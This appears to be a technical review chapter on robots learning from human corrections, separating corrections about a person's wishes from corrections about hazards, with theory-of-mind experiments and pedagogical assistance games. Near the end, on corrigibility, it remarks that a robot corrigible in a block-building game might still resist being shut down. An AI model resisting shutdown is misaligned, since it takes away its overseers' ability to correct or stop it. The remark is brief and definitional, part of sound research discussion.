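The number α sets how far one push moves the estimate. If the bent path brings the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up. The rule comes from the noisily rational model. It approximates the most probable θ, assuming that the person prefers better paths and dislikes effort, and that the prior is bell-shaped around the robot's first guess.

In the corridor example, each route has two features. The length is 0.4 for the short way and 0.6 for the long way, and the corridor feature is 1 if the robot uses the short corridor and 0 if it doesn't. The robot starts with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on the corridor, so the short way scores −0.4 and the long way −0.6. The supervisor sends it the long way. The feature difference, long way minus short way, is +0.2 for length and −1 for the corridor, so with α = 0.5 the new weights are −0.9 and −0.5.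 The short way now scores −0.86 and the long way −0.54.

The robot will take the long way from then on, whether or not there is a puddle. If she lets it, the planned path and her preferred path are the same, so the difference is zero and the estimate doesn't change. Only a push in the other direction can bring the robot back. The robot has also learned to mind long trips a little less, although her correction had nothing to do with length. Losey and colleagues noticed this side effect in real corrections, where someone lowering a mug often tilts it by accident. Their remedy is to update only the feature the person most probably meant to change. Here, that would leave the weight on length unchanged, but the robot would still learn to dislike the corridor.

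Losey and colleagues assume that the robot knows its own state, such as its position and velocity, so only θ is hidden. They reason that an intervention shows the planned path to be wrong and "therefore the underlying objective function" to be wrong too. But a puddle on the floor can make the path wrong even when the objective is right. Their examples also mix the two kinds of error. The robot changes its weights both when a mug is tilted so far that the coffee will spill and when it is carried higher than the person likes.

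Learning weights helps when the correction expresses a wish. If a person pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the arm also keeps clear of the next. But the robot generalizes just as widely when the correction was about a hazard. In their user studies, Losey and colleagues gave the robot a wrong objective at the start and asked people to correct it. People succeeded in teaching it and preferred it to a robot that did not learn. The studies were designed so that every correction responded to a wrong objective, so the results support learning weights only from corrections of that kind.

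Keeping track of uncertainty helps with part of the problem. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a coffee-carrying robot away from her laptop. Because the laptop is next to a table, the robot also learns to avoid the table, though she may be happy to have coffee carried over it. Their robot estimates the weight she gives each feature with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, which also records how sure the robot is of each weight. The robot can then be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table, and it can choose a starting position that lets it learn the most from the next correction.

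A robot could use the same idea to choose a dry day for its next attempt at the corridor. But Losey and O'Malley assume that the robot and the human both see the environment and agree on the list of features, so the only uncertainty is about what she wants. Their filter lets θ drift a little between corrections, which gives later corrections more weight. The estimate itself doesn't change between corrections, though, so if the robot has wrongly inferred that she dislikes the corridor, its estimate will still reflect that mistake after the floor dries.

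### A push that no known wish explains

Sometimes the real reason for a correction is not among the robot's hypotheses. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table. Her push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so under the ordinary rule the robot infers that she wants the arm low.

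Their solution is to ask how well any wish the robot knows about would explain the push. Usually the modeller fixes β, the parameter that governs a person's errors, in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it afresh from each push and read it as the robot's confidence that it understands her, which they later named situational confidence:

β̂ = k / (2 · (‖uᴴ‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here uᴴ is the push, measured as turning forces on the robot's joints, and ‖uᴴ‖² is its squared size. u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of joint forces, which is seven for the paper's robot arm. If she pushes straight down and the arm moves closer to the table, she has wasted little effort, and β̂ is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm drops a little, a much gentler push would have produced the same drop, so she probably wanted something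 else. If her push has a squared size of 10, β̂ is 3.5 when the gentlest push has a squared size of 9, and 0.5 when it has a squared size of 3.

The robot turns β̂ into a probability that the correction was relevant, meaning that it concerned a feature the robot knows. The lower this probability, the more the robot shrinks its usual update, from the full update when the correction is certainly relevant to no update when it is certainly irrelevant.

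To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. They then computed β̂ as if the robot had known only some of these features. Confidence was close to zero for pushes meant to change a feature the robot didn't know, and significantly higher for pushes meant to change one it did (p = 0.0017). The pushes meant to change an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot with the ordinary rule would have learned from them.

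In a second experiment, 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. When the feature was missing, the robot's path stayed significantly closer to the ideal with the new method than with the ordinary rule (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. The groups were small, and ten of the 12 people in the second experiment had technical backgrounds, but the method had the effect it was designed to have.

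*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to full demonstrations and describes what a robot might do when confidence is low for every θ it can represent. A robot working jointly with someone can stop and ask what she meant. One doing its own task near a person can dismiss the correction and carry on. It can also plan for the average of its beliefs, which amounts to ignoring the correction if confidence is zero for every θ.

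For a robot that is heading for a puddle, carrying on is the worst of these options. Under the hazard reading, the robot should comply for the next few seconds but leave its beliefs about her wishes unchanged. Dismissing the correction treats these two decisions as one. The experiments could not show this difference because Bobu and colleagues assumed that the robot could see where the objects and the person were.

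Even a small chance of an unseen hazard can be reason enough for the robot to comply. Suppose it can see that the floor is dry and has learned over months of work that she doesn't mind robots, but she sends it the long way anyway. Suppose also that on each trip there is a 5 per cent chance of a danger its sensors miss, such as a hospital bed about to come round the corner. If she still corrects the robot with probability 0.9 when there is a danger and 0.05 when there isn't, the probability of a hidden danger after the correction is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 0.49. The short corridor is then worth about −0.9, so the robot should turn back.

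With these payoffs, the robot should turn back if the chance of a hidden danger was above about 2.7 per cent before the correction. If she corrected the robot for no reason on 30 per cent of trips instead of 5, the threshold would be about 14 per cent. So the conclusion that she has seen something is better supported when she rarely slips and when she is standing where the robot's camera cannot see. A second correction within the same minute supports it further, raising the probability of a hidden danger to 0.94 if her slips are independent.

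A robot that learns nothing from low-confidence corrections will often get that second push. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, notes that participants had to keep correcting the robot when it lacked the relevant feature. When Bobu pooled demonstrations of a wish that the robot could represent, the robot's belief settled on the right θ with high confidence, even though some were clumsy. Demonstrations of a wish it could not represent left confidence low however many it saw. A robot can therefore learn over time that something is missing, but low confidence does not reveal whether the missing thing is a wish or a fact. To find out, it has to look, wait, ask, or search a record of the human's orders for signs of a missing wish.

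High confidence can mislead the robot more than low confidence does. When the supervisor sees a puddle and sends the robot the long way, she acts exactly as someone who disliked robots in the corridor would, with no wasted effort. If the robot has a feature for using the corridor, β̂ is high and the method makes the full update. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a wish outside the robot's list may still look like a slightly noisy version of one on it, and that a longer list makes this more common. Situational confidence detects corrections that look strange to the robot, so it seldom detects a hazard stop.

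The remedy is to include hidden facts as well as wishes in the robot's hypotheses, as the partially observable assistance game does. When she pushes the robot away from her body, it would then weigh the possibility that she wants more distance against the possibility that there is a hot pan behind it that it cannot see.

### When people step in

These calculations depend on how often she corrects the robot with good reason and how often without. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes in holes of matching colours, and could take hold of the arm whenever they chose. The robot was programmed to succeed on 75 per cent of trials for half of them and 25 per cent for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the arm moved efficiently,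 made its target obvious early, or hid its target. They falsely told participants that the robot was learning from them.

People corrected the good robot more readily than the bad one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and leave it alone. They missed 2.8 per cent of the good robot's failures and 11.3 per cent of the bad robot's, and needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the good robot's successes and 2.0 per cent of the bad robot's. They also stepped in earlier with the good robot, after about 13.6 seconds instead of 14.8 when its motion made the target obvious. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and stop it at the first sign of trouble, while giving a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Making the target obvious had no significant effect on accuracy.

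With these rates in place of 0.9 and 0.05, a single correction in the corridor means different things for the two robots. For the good robot, a wet floor and a dislike each have a probability of 0.37, and the probability that she had no reason is 0.30. For the bad robot, the first two probabilities rise to 0.48 and the third falls to 0.09. If the floor then turns out to be dry, the probability of a dislike is 0.52 for the good robot and 0.83 for the bad one. The rates come from placing blocks, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a hospital corridor, but a robot should take its own record into account when it interprets a correction.

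The meaning of silence is less clear. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to trust silence less when the robot is good, and report that 7.1 per cent of the good robot's uncorrected trials were failures, against 4.1 per cent for the bad robot. These percentages are hard to reconcile with their other figures. If the bad robot planned to fail on three trials in four and people missed 11 per cent of the failures, about a quarter of its uncorrected trials should have been failures. The good robot's share should have been about 1 per cent. On those numbers, silence is better evidence of success when the robot is good, as one would expect if supervisors step in at the first doubt. Each of the six groups had only ten people, and the timing analysis treated trials by the same person as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

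Timing may also carry information about what she wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same task. They trained a model to use seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the right hole, to predict when a person would step in. It did better than a model that used only the path's efficiency, which is how learning from corrections usually represents the noisily rational human. The comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that people respond to the whole motion and not just its latest moment, because both models could use the whole motion and differed only in their features.

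A later analysis, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), gives better evidence on that point. It uses 876 of these corrections, leaving out those made in the last tenth of the path. One of its models assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until she steps in. This model predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Shuffling the order of the values that the models used significantly worsened the predictions of five of the six models, so the order of events mattered.

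Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald could also better guess early on which hole a person was aiming for if they knew when she stepped in, as well as where she took hold of the arm and which way she first moved it. This held for corrections in the first 90 per cent of the path. Once she had let go, the timing added nothing, because people released the arm almost exactly over the right hole.

In all three analyses, everyone could see the colours and wanted the shapes in the matching holes. The person had no hidden fact or private wish to act on, so the data cannot show whether the timing of a correction distinguishes the two. It might, because a supervisor who dislikes robots in the corridor knows this before the robot sets off and can stop it as soon as it turns that way, whereas she may notice a puddle only when the robot is almost in it. If half of her hazard stops came late but only a tenth of her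 preference stops did, a late stop would favour a hazard over a preference by five to one. The robot would have to allow for its own record here too, since people wait longer before correcting a robot that often fails.

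## How people tell what someone knows from what they want

A porter who watches the supervisor send the robot the long way round faces the same puzzle as the robot, and may solve it by noticing where she is. If she is looking down the short corridor, she may have seen a puddle. If she is in her office, following the robot on a map, and nobody has phoned her, a puddle cannot be her reason. In the corridor calculation, one correction would then raise the probability that she dislikes robots in the short corridor to 0.67, the same as if the robot had found the floor dry. Psychologists call the skill of explaining behaviour by what people see, believe and want "theory of mind" or "mentalizing". Their leading mathematical account of it closely resembles the robot's calculation.

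### Running a planner backwards

The account models a person as seeing part of the world, forming beliefs from what she sees, and planning an efficient way to get what she wants if those beliefs are true. An observer uses this model in reverse, looking for the beliefs and wants that would have led to the actions he saw. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used this approach to model how people attribute beliefs and desires jointly. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested such a model in two experiments.

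Let b₀ be the person's belief before she looks, o what she sees, b₁ her belief afterwards and a her action. In the notation used so far, the observer's conclusion is:

P(θ, b₀, b₁, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, θ) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, θ, s)

The final factor, P(b₀, θ, s), is the prior, here over combinations of initial belief, wants and world state. P(o | s) is the probability that she sees o if the state is s, which depends on where she stands. Baker and colleagues assume that she notices everything in her line of sight. P(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how she revises her belief, which for a rational person follows Bayes' rule. P(a | b₁, θ) is the noisily rational choice rule, with the value of each action calculated from her beliefs, whether or not they are true. Each step she walks lowers that value slightly.

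Her action is evidence about the state only because the state affects what she sees, which affects what she believes. If she can't see the floor, P(o | s) is the same for a wet floor as for a dry one, so her detour is no evidence about puddles. For a longer sequence, the observer also multiplies by the factors for each later look and action, allowing her belief to change while θ stays fixed.

The partially observable assistance game has nearly the same structure, but both of its players start from the same correct prior, so the human is mistaken only when her observations mislead her. Here she may start with a false belief that the observer has to discover.

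### The student and the food trucks

In the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, and a spot may be empty. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

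If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck. If he had preferred Lebanese to Korean, he would have stayed at the second. So he likes Mexican best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and he went round the building because he thought the Mexican truck might be there. The participants drew the same conclusions, although there was no Mexican truck in the scene.

An observer learns much less from the first half of his walk. Suppose Korean food is worth 6 to him, Mexican food is worth v, and going round the building subtracts 1. If he gives the Mexican truck a probability p of being there and isn't interested in Lebanese food, the trip is worthwhile when p · (v − 6) is more than 1. With v at 10, he needs only a probability above 0.25. With v at 8 he needs more than 0.5, and with v at 7 the trip is never worthwhile. An observer who sees him set off can tell that his desire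 and belief are strong enough together, but can't tell a weak desire with a firm belief from a strong desire with a doubtful one.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows this ambiguity with a model given only one still image of the student. When he is beside the wall heading back towards the Korean truck, the model infers with high confidence that he has seen the far spot and likes Mexican best. When he is heading the other way, the model's most probable explanation is that he dislikes Korean food and doesn't know what is behind the wall. It also gives some probability to his knowing the Lebanese truck is there and wanting it, and to his wrongly expecting the Mexican truck. Chandra and colleagues collected no human judgements of this scene.

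Baker and colleagues showed short animations to 16 people from a university subject pool and analysed 73 of the animations. The animations differed in which trucks were present, the shape of the building, the starting point and the path, and they marked the area the student could see at each step. After each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

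The researchers compared the ratings with the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations for individual scenarios, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last column is for the second experiment, in which participants had to work out where the trucks were.

| Model | What he likes | What he believed | Where the trucks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
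| He always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from his movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A student who always knows where every truck is would never walk round the building to a Lebanese truck and then come back for Korean food. A model that assumes he has this knowledge can explain the most revealing walks only as mistakes. The model leaves out perception as well as false belief, since a person who knows everything learns nothing by looking. Baker and colleagues did not test a model that left out perception alone. Leaving out false beliefs also made the estimates of the student's tastes worse, as one would expect if people infer beliefs and tastes together.

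If walking is free, he would look behind the building whenever p · (v − 6) is above zero, so even the slightest chance of something better would be enough. His going there would then be almost no evidence of what he expected to find.

The model based on movement cues is harder to dismiss. It has no representation of a mind and only adds up weighted cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck or towards an alternative. Yet it matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fell into two clusters and missed the gradations in people's ratings, and that it was the worst model of the student's tastes. The better reason to prefer the full model is that it did well in both experiments with its error parameter β retuned. The cue-based model needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second,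 where it still did poorly.

### Learning facts from someone whose tastes are known

In the second experiment, participants knew what the student wanted but not what he could see. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood in the north, west and east spots in an unknown order. The student always preferred Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, but the Colombian one was always open. The 176 online participants looked at 19 paths and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was.

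On one path, the student saw the north spot, walked until he could see the west spot, then went back to eat at the north one. He left the north cart at first, so it wasn't an open Afghani cart. He came back to it without checking the east, so he knew that nothing better was there. The Burmese cart must therefore be in the north, the Colombian cart in the east, and the Afghani cart closed in the west. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement. On another path, he looked at all three spots and then returned to the west. Participants were less sure about this one, because several combinations of open and closed carts would explain the longer path.

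A robot reasons in the same way when it has learned over months that its supervisor doesn't mind robots and so takes her detour as a sign of a hidden danger.

### Helping someone who is mistaken

The right help often depends on what the other person knows, and psychologists have used this to study children too young to answer questions about belief. In a 2009 study by Buttelmann and colleagues, an adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other. The adult then tried to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had been out of the room during the move, 18-month-olds tended to fetch the toy from the other box. If he had watched the move, they tended to help him open the empty box, since he evidently wanted something other than the toy.

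The adult did the same thing in both conditions, and only what he had seen differed. If the result holds, toddlers use what a person has seen to interpret his actions. But Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported a failed replication in 2018. Even the original result doesn't prove that toddlers attribute false beliefs, since a child might help differently simply because the adult had been out of the room. The study is therefore weak support for the claim that the skill appears so early.

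In a 2013 study by Martin and Olson, an adult asked three-year-olds for a particular object that would not serve its purpose, such as a cracked cup for water. Children often handed over a working one instead. They took the request as evidence that the adult wanted to drink or pour water and was mistaken about the cup. A child who explained the request only by what the adult wanted would have concluded that she liked cracked cups. The children could see the crack and tell what the cup was for, whereas a robot that receives an odd order often has no independent evidence about either the facts or the goal.

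### Sentences about what someone believes

People also judge statements about belief, such as "she thinks the key is in box 1", even though they can't check them directly. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, used a computer game to study how people do this. A player wanted one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and the keys might be hidden in boxes. The player knew what was in each box, but the 100 participants did not. They watched the player move, marked which gems were likely goals, and rated statements about the player's beliefs from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

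In one scenario, the player picks up a red key that only one gem requires, which makes it clear which gem the player wants. Getting that gem also takes a blue key. When the player walks past box 1, participants use the inferred goal to conclude that the player does not think the box contains a blue key, because otherwise the player would have stopped. A model that infers goals and beliefs together had a correlation of 0.92 with the belief ratings and 0.93 with the goal ratings. A model that assumed the player always moves closer to the gem, ignoring keys, had correlations of 0.04 and 0.17.

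That player was never wrong, so working out the player's beliefs was the same as working out what was in the boxes. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) removed this simplification in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their player could be ignorant or mistaken, and might open a box and find it empty. The researchers asked 42 people to write sentences about what the player believed, then had two groups, of 94 and 104 people, rate a selection of them. One group rated sentences about the player's current beliefs, and the other rated sentences about the player's initial beliefs.

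Ying and colleagues' model translates each sentence into a condition on the player's probabilities. It counts "the player believes a key is in box 1" as true if the player gives this a probability of at least 0.75. The threshold is 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "must". They chose these thresholds to fit the ratings. The model then calculates the probability that the condition holds, given the player's moves.

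The full model's correlation with the ratings was 0.76. It fell to 0.10 for a version in which the player always knows where the keys are. A version in which the player doesn't plan to collect keys reached 0.58 for current beliefs but only 0.07 for initial ones. Judging what a player thought at the start requires working out why the player went to one box before another, which makes sense only if the player had a plan. The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached at most 0.52 and 0.23, but they are older models, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

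### Learning from someone with a different goal

Copying an expert is useful only if she wants something similar to what the learner wants. A visitor who sees a crowd heading for a famous Italian restaurant learns little if he wants Asian food. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people consider this before they decide to watch anyone.

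In one treasure hunt experiment, each player wants one of three chests. A red or blue barrier may block a chest, and passing it takes an amulet of the same colour. The map has several wizards of each colour, but only one of each colour has an amulet. The participant doesn't know which wizards have the amulets, but knows that the other player, controlled by a computer, does. The two players may want different chests. At each step the participant can either watch the other player move, for a small penalty, or move, for a larger one.

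The model of Ying and colleagues works out the value of watching by averaging over the goals g that the other player may have:

U(watch) = Σ P(g) · U(watch | g)

For each goal, the model estimates how much seeing the other player's next moves would shorten the participant's own search, then subtracts a penalty for watching. The participant should keep watching only while that is better than searching alone. Across 54 versions of the game, with 222 people recruited, the model's number of watching steps correlated with people's at 0.83. The correlation between two halves of the participants was 0.80, so the model matched people about as well as they matched each other.

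On one map, participants stopped watching after about three steps, when a turn to the right revealed which wizard the other player was heading for. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for seven steps. On another map, they stopped after about four steps, once it was clear that the other player's goal would not help them, while a simulated observer who assumed that both players wanted the same thing kept watching. Over all the maps, people spent 77.4 points on average, compared with 76.7 for the full model and 83.7 for that observer. People spent slightly more than the full model partly because they watched a step or two longer than necessary, perhaps in case the other player's last move was a mistake.

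The participants knew whether the other player was an expert and had only to infer that player's goal, so the experiment shows that people allow for different goals when they already know who is informed. Ying and colleagues leave open how people learn from someone who has imperfect information and a different goal, as a robot's supervisor often does.

### Where people go wrong

In the adult experiments that tested beliefs as well as wants, participants could see what the other person could see, or knew enough about the layout to work it out. Under these conditions, their judgements usually separated beliefs from wants as the model predicts. Most of the evidence comes from simple grid games, and Baker and colleagues tested only adults.

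People apply a stricter standard for knowledge than the model does. In one scene from Ying and colleagues' sentence study, the player walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. The model counts a true belief as knowledge, so it rated the statement that the player does not know which box holds the red key as less likely than not. People rated it as more likely than not, apparently because the player had not yet looked inside. For statements about what the player knew at the start, the model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.31. A porter who is asked whether someone knew the floor was wet might therefore say no if she had only guessed correctly, even though her guess would explain her detour just as well as knowledge would.

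People also miss implications that take several steps to work out. In the same scene, the player looked in box 1 first and turned out to need a red key, so the player hadn't initially thought the key was most likely in box 2. The model therefore gave a rating of zero to the statement that the player initially thought box 2 was the most likely place, but people's ratings of that statement rose as the scene continued.

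Baker and colleagues also suggest that observers may expect people to plan well even in matters where people usually plan badly. Such an observer would explain a supervisor's mistake by a wish she doesn't have or a hazard that isn't there. Baker and colleagues left five walks out of their analysis because no rational student would have taken them, so their results do not show how people interpret a plain mistake.

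## Actions and words chosen to teach

Until now the supervisor has acted to get a delivery made, and the robot has learned what it could by watching her. If she knows that it is watching, she may also choose an action to teach it something. For example, she might lead it on a detour wider than anyone in a hurry would take, to make the lesson clear. The robot can read her action literally, as an attempt to get the task done, or pragmatically, as chosen partly to inform whoever is watching. It can learn more from the same detour if it reads it pragmatically.

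### A teacher, a learner and three routes

Suppose the supervisor walks a new robot to the ward. The robot thinks she is equally likely to mind or not mind having robots in the short corridor. She can take the short corridor, the long way, or an even longer detour that stays well clear of the corridor's entrance. If she were thinking only of getting to the ward, she would choose among these routes with the probabilities in the first two rows of the table. If she doesn't mind robots in the short corridor, she likes it and the long way equally, because the long way passes the coffee machine.

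| | Short corridor | Long way | Wide detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds and is just walking | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| She doesn't mind and is just walking | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Literal robot's probability that she minds | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| She minds and is teaching | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| She doesn't mind and is teaching | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Pragmatic robot's probability that she minds | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

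The literal robot applies Bayes' rule to the first two rows. After she takes the long way, its probability that she minds is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.45), or 0.57, so it learns very little from the route she would most naturally take.

A teacher works out the literal robot's row for herself, and then favours the routes that would lead the robot to the truth:

P_teach(a | θ) ∝ P_literal(θ | a)^α

The exponent α sets how carefully she teaches. At α = 0 she picks a route at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the most revealing one. The table uses α = 2. For the case where she minds, squaring 0.18, 0.57 and 0.75 gives about 0.03, 0.33 and 0.56, and dividing each square by their sum gives her new probabilities. She now takes the wide detour 61 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent.

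The pragmatic robot applies Bayes' rule to the two rows for the teacher. A wide detour raises its probability that she minds robots to 0.90 instead of 0.75. It also learns more from the plain long way, because a teacher who didn't mind robots would probably have used the short corridor to show that. The reasoning can be repeated, with a teacher who anticipates the pragmatic robot and a robot that anticipates her. One more round brings the probability to 0.73 after the long way and 0.99 after the wide detour.

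### Showing versus doing

People do change their behaviour in this way when they know someone will learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, used the recursion to predict these changes and tested the predictions in two online experiments. In one, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goal squares. The researchers asked one group simply to reach the goal. They told the other group that a partner who did not know the goal would see their path, and that their bonus depended on how well the partner did.

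For two of the goals, the model predicts that a teacher will favour a particular route. For example, going up and then right rules out a goal in the bottom corner sooner than going right and then up. In three attempts at each goal, the people who were showing took the revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the others, even though reaching the goal already revealed it. They also swerved more on the way to the remaining goal (0.83 swerving paths on average, against 0.26), which the model had not predicted.

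The other experiment used the grid of coloured tiles described earlier. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and participants knew which of the eight possible combinations applied. Those who were only earning points took efficient routes. Those who knew that a learner would apply the lesson to another grid walked over several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They visited a wider variety of colours, scoring 0.50 against 0.39 on a standard measure of spread. An ordinary planning model fitted the first group better, and the teaching model fitted the second. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also learned more from the second group, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching.

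How the learner interprets a demonstration also matters. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) had new participants watch earlier demonstrations, only some of which were meant to teach. The researchers told some watchers that the demonstrator had meant to communicate and others that she had not. Participants learned better when the demonstrator had meant to teach, and also when they believed she had. People therefore seem able to use a pragmatic reading of demonstrations, at least in a task with coloured tiles.

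### Teaching inside the game

The teacher in these experiments earned money when the learner did well. In an assistance game, the human's only reason to teach is that a better-informed robot helps her more, so teaching benefits her whenever the extra help outweighs the detour it requires.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built teaching into the solution of the game. Their human is noisily rational, but the value Q of each of her actions includes its effect on the robot's beliefs and later actions. The robot uses her choice rule as its likelihood, which makes the problem circular, because Q depends on how the robot interprets her actions and that interpretation depends on Q. Working back from the end of the task, they compute a fixed point for each step, where her choices are sensible given the robot's interpretation and its interpretation is correct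 given her choices.

In one example, a woman wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits instead of chopping the spinach. The literal robot fails to realise that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and they make soup together. She acts the same way in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

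Fisac and colleagues also solved a version with four recipes in which the robot starts with no information about which one the human wants. The table gives the probability that the pair cooks the right dish.

| How reliably she picks the better action | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly | 0.71 | 1.00 |

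With a very erratic human, both robots do about as well as guessing. The pragmatic robot gains most when she is fairly reliable. But in the literal column, the human also ignores what the robot is learning, so the gap combines the benefits of her teaching and the robot's interpretation. The humans were simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot's model assumed.

### What "corrigible" means in one round

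Solving for a fixed point at every step takes too long for most real tasks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which the robot can stop after one round of the recursion. In its example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block, and then the robot adds the fourth. The person wants either a low shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

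A block at the side fits both shapes. The literal robot assumes that someone who wants the low shape always starts at the side, and that someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If it gave the low shape a probability of b beforehand, then after a block at the side the probability is

2b / (1 + b)

and no amount of confidence in her good sense can push it higher. With b = 0.2, it comes to one third, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had begun with a block on top, the low shape would already have been out of reach. Whenever b is below one third, someone who wants the low shape has no move that will get it.

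The paper calls such a robot incorrigible. A robot is corrigible in this sense if, whatever it believed at the start, the human has some action that conveys her goal and gets the robot to pursue it. AI safety researchers usually use the word more broadly, for a system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. The block-building game has no off switch, so a robot that is corrigible there might still resist being shut down.

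The remedy is to imagine a person dealing with a literal robot that sometimes errs. With b = 0.2 and the robot's own error parameter set to 1, this robot follows a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. If she wants the tall shape, starting at the side is worth 1.32 on average and starting on top is worth 1.76, so she should start on top. If she wants the low shape, starting at the side is worth 0.68 and starting on top −0.24, so she should start at the side. Because her best first move now depends on her goal, a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can conclude that she wants the low shape, and adds its own block at the side.

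The paper proves that one round gives an optimal policy pair whenever no two goals share a best teaching move and those moves do not hurt performance on the task. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each party.

The proof assumes a perfectly rational human. Someone who wants the tall shape has only a slight reason to avoid the side if the imagined literal robot almost never errs, or if it errs so often that her move hardly affects it. Real people may not act on a difference that small. The evidence comes from calculations for this one building task, with no human participants.

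### Teaching with two secrets

The person in the block game has only one thing to teach, but the supervisor may want to report a puddle or convey a dislike, and the robot may not know which. Suppose the robot gives a probability of one third each to a puddle in the short corridor, a dislike of robots there, and nothing wrong. Suppose also that when she is just walking, she chooses among the three routes with the same probabilities whether the problem is a puddle or a dislike, and that these are the probabilities in the first row of the table above. She then takes the wide detour.

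| After a wide detour | Nothing wrong | Puddle | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The pragmatic robot is now almost certain that something is wrong with the corridor, but it still can't tell whether the cause is the puddle or the dislike. Further rounds don't help, because the literal robot gives the two explanations equal probability after every route. The teacher therefore chooses her route the same way in both cases, and the pragmatic robot learns nothing from her choice about which is true. By exaggerating, she can convey how strongly she wants the robot out of the corridor, but not why.

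If both of them can see that the floor is dry and know that she would only be teaching what she wants, the wide detour raises the probability of a dislike to 0.90, as in the earlier calculation. A pragmatic robot that wrongly assumes this when she is warning it about a puddle also reaches 0.90, whereas a literal robot with the same mistaken assumption stops at 0.75. The pragmatic robot's error is larger because it takes the effort she put into the detour as further evidence of a dislike she doesn't have.

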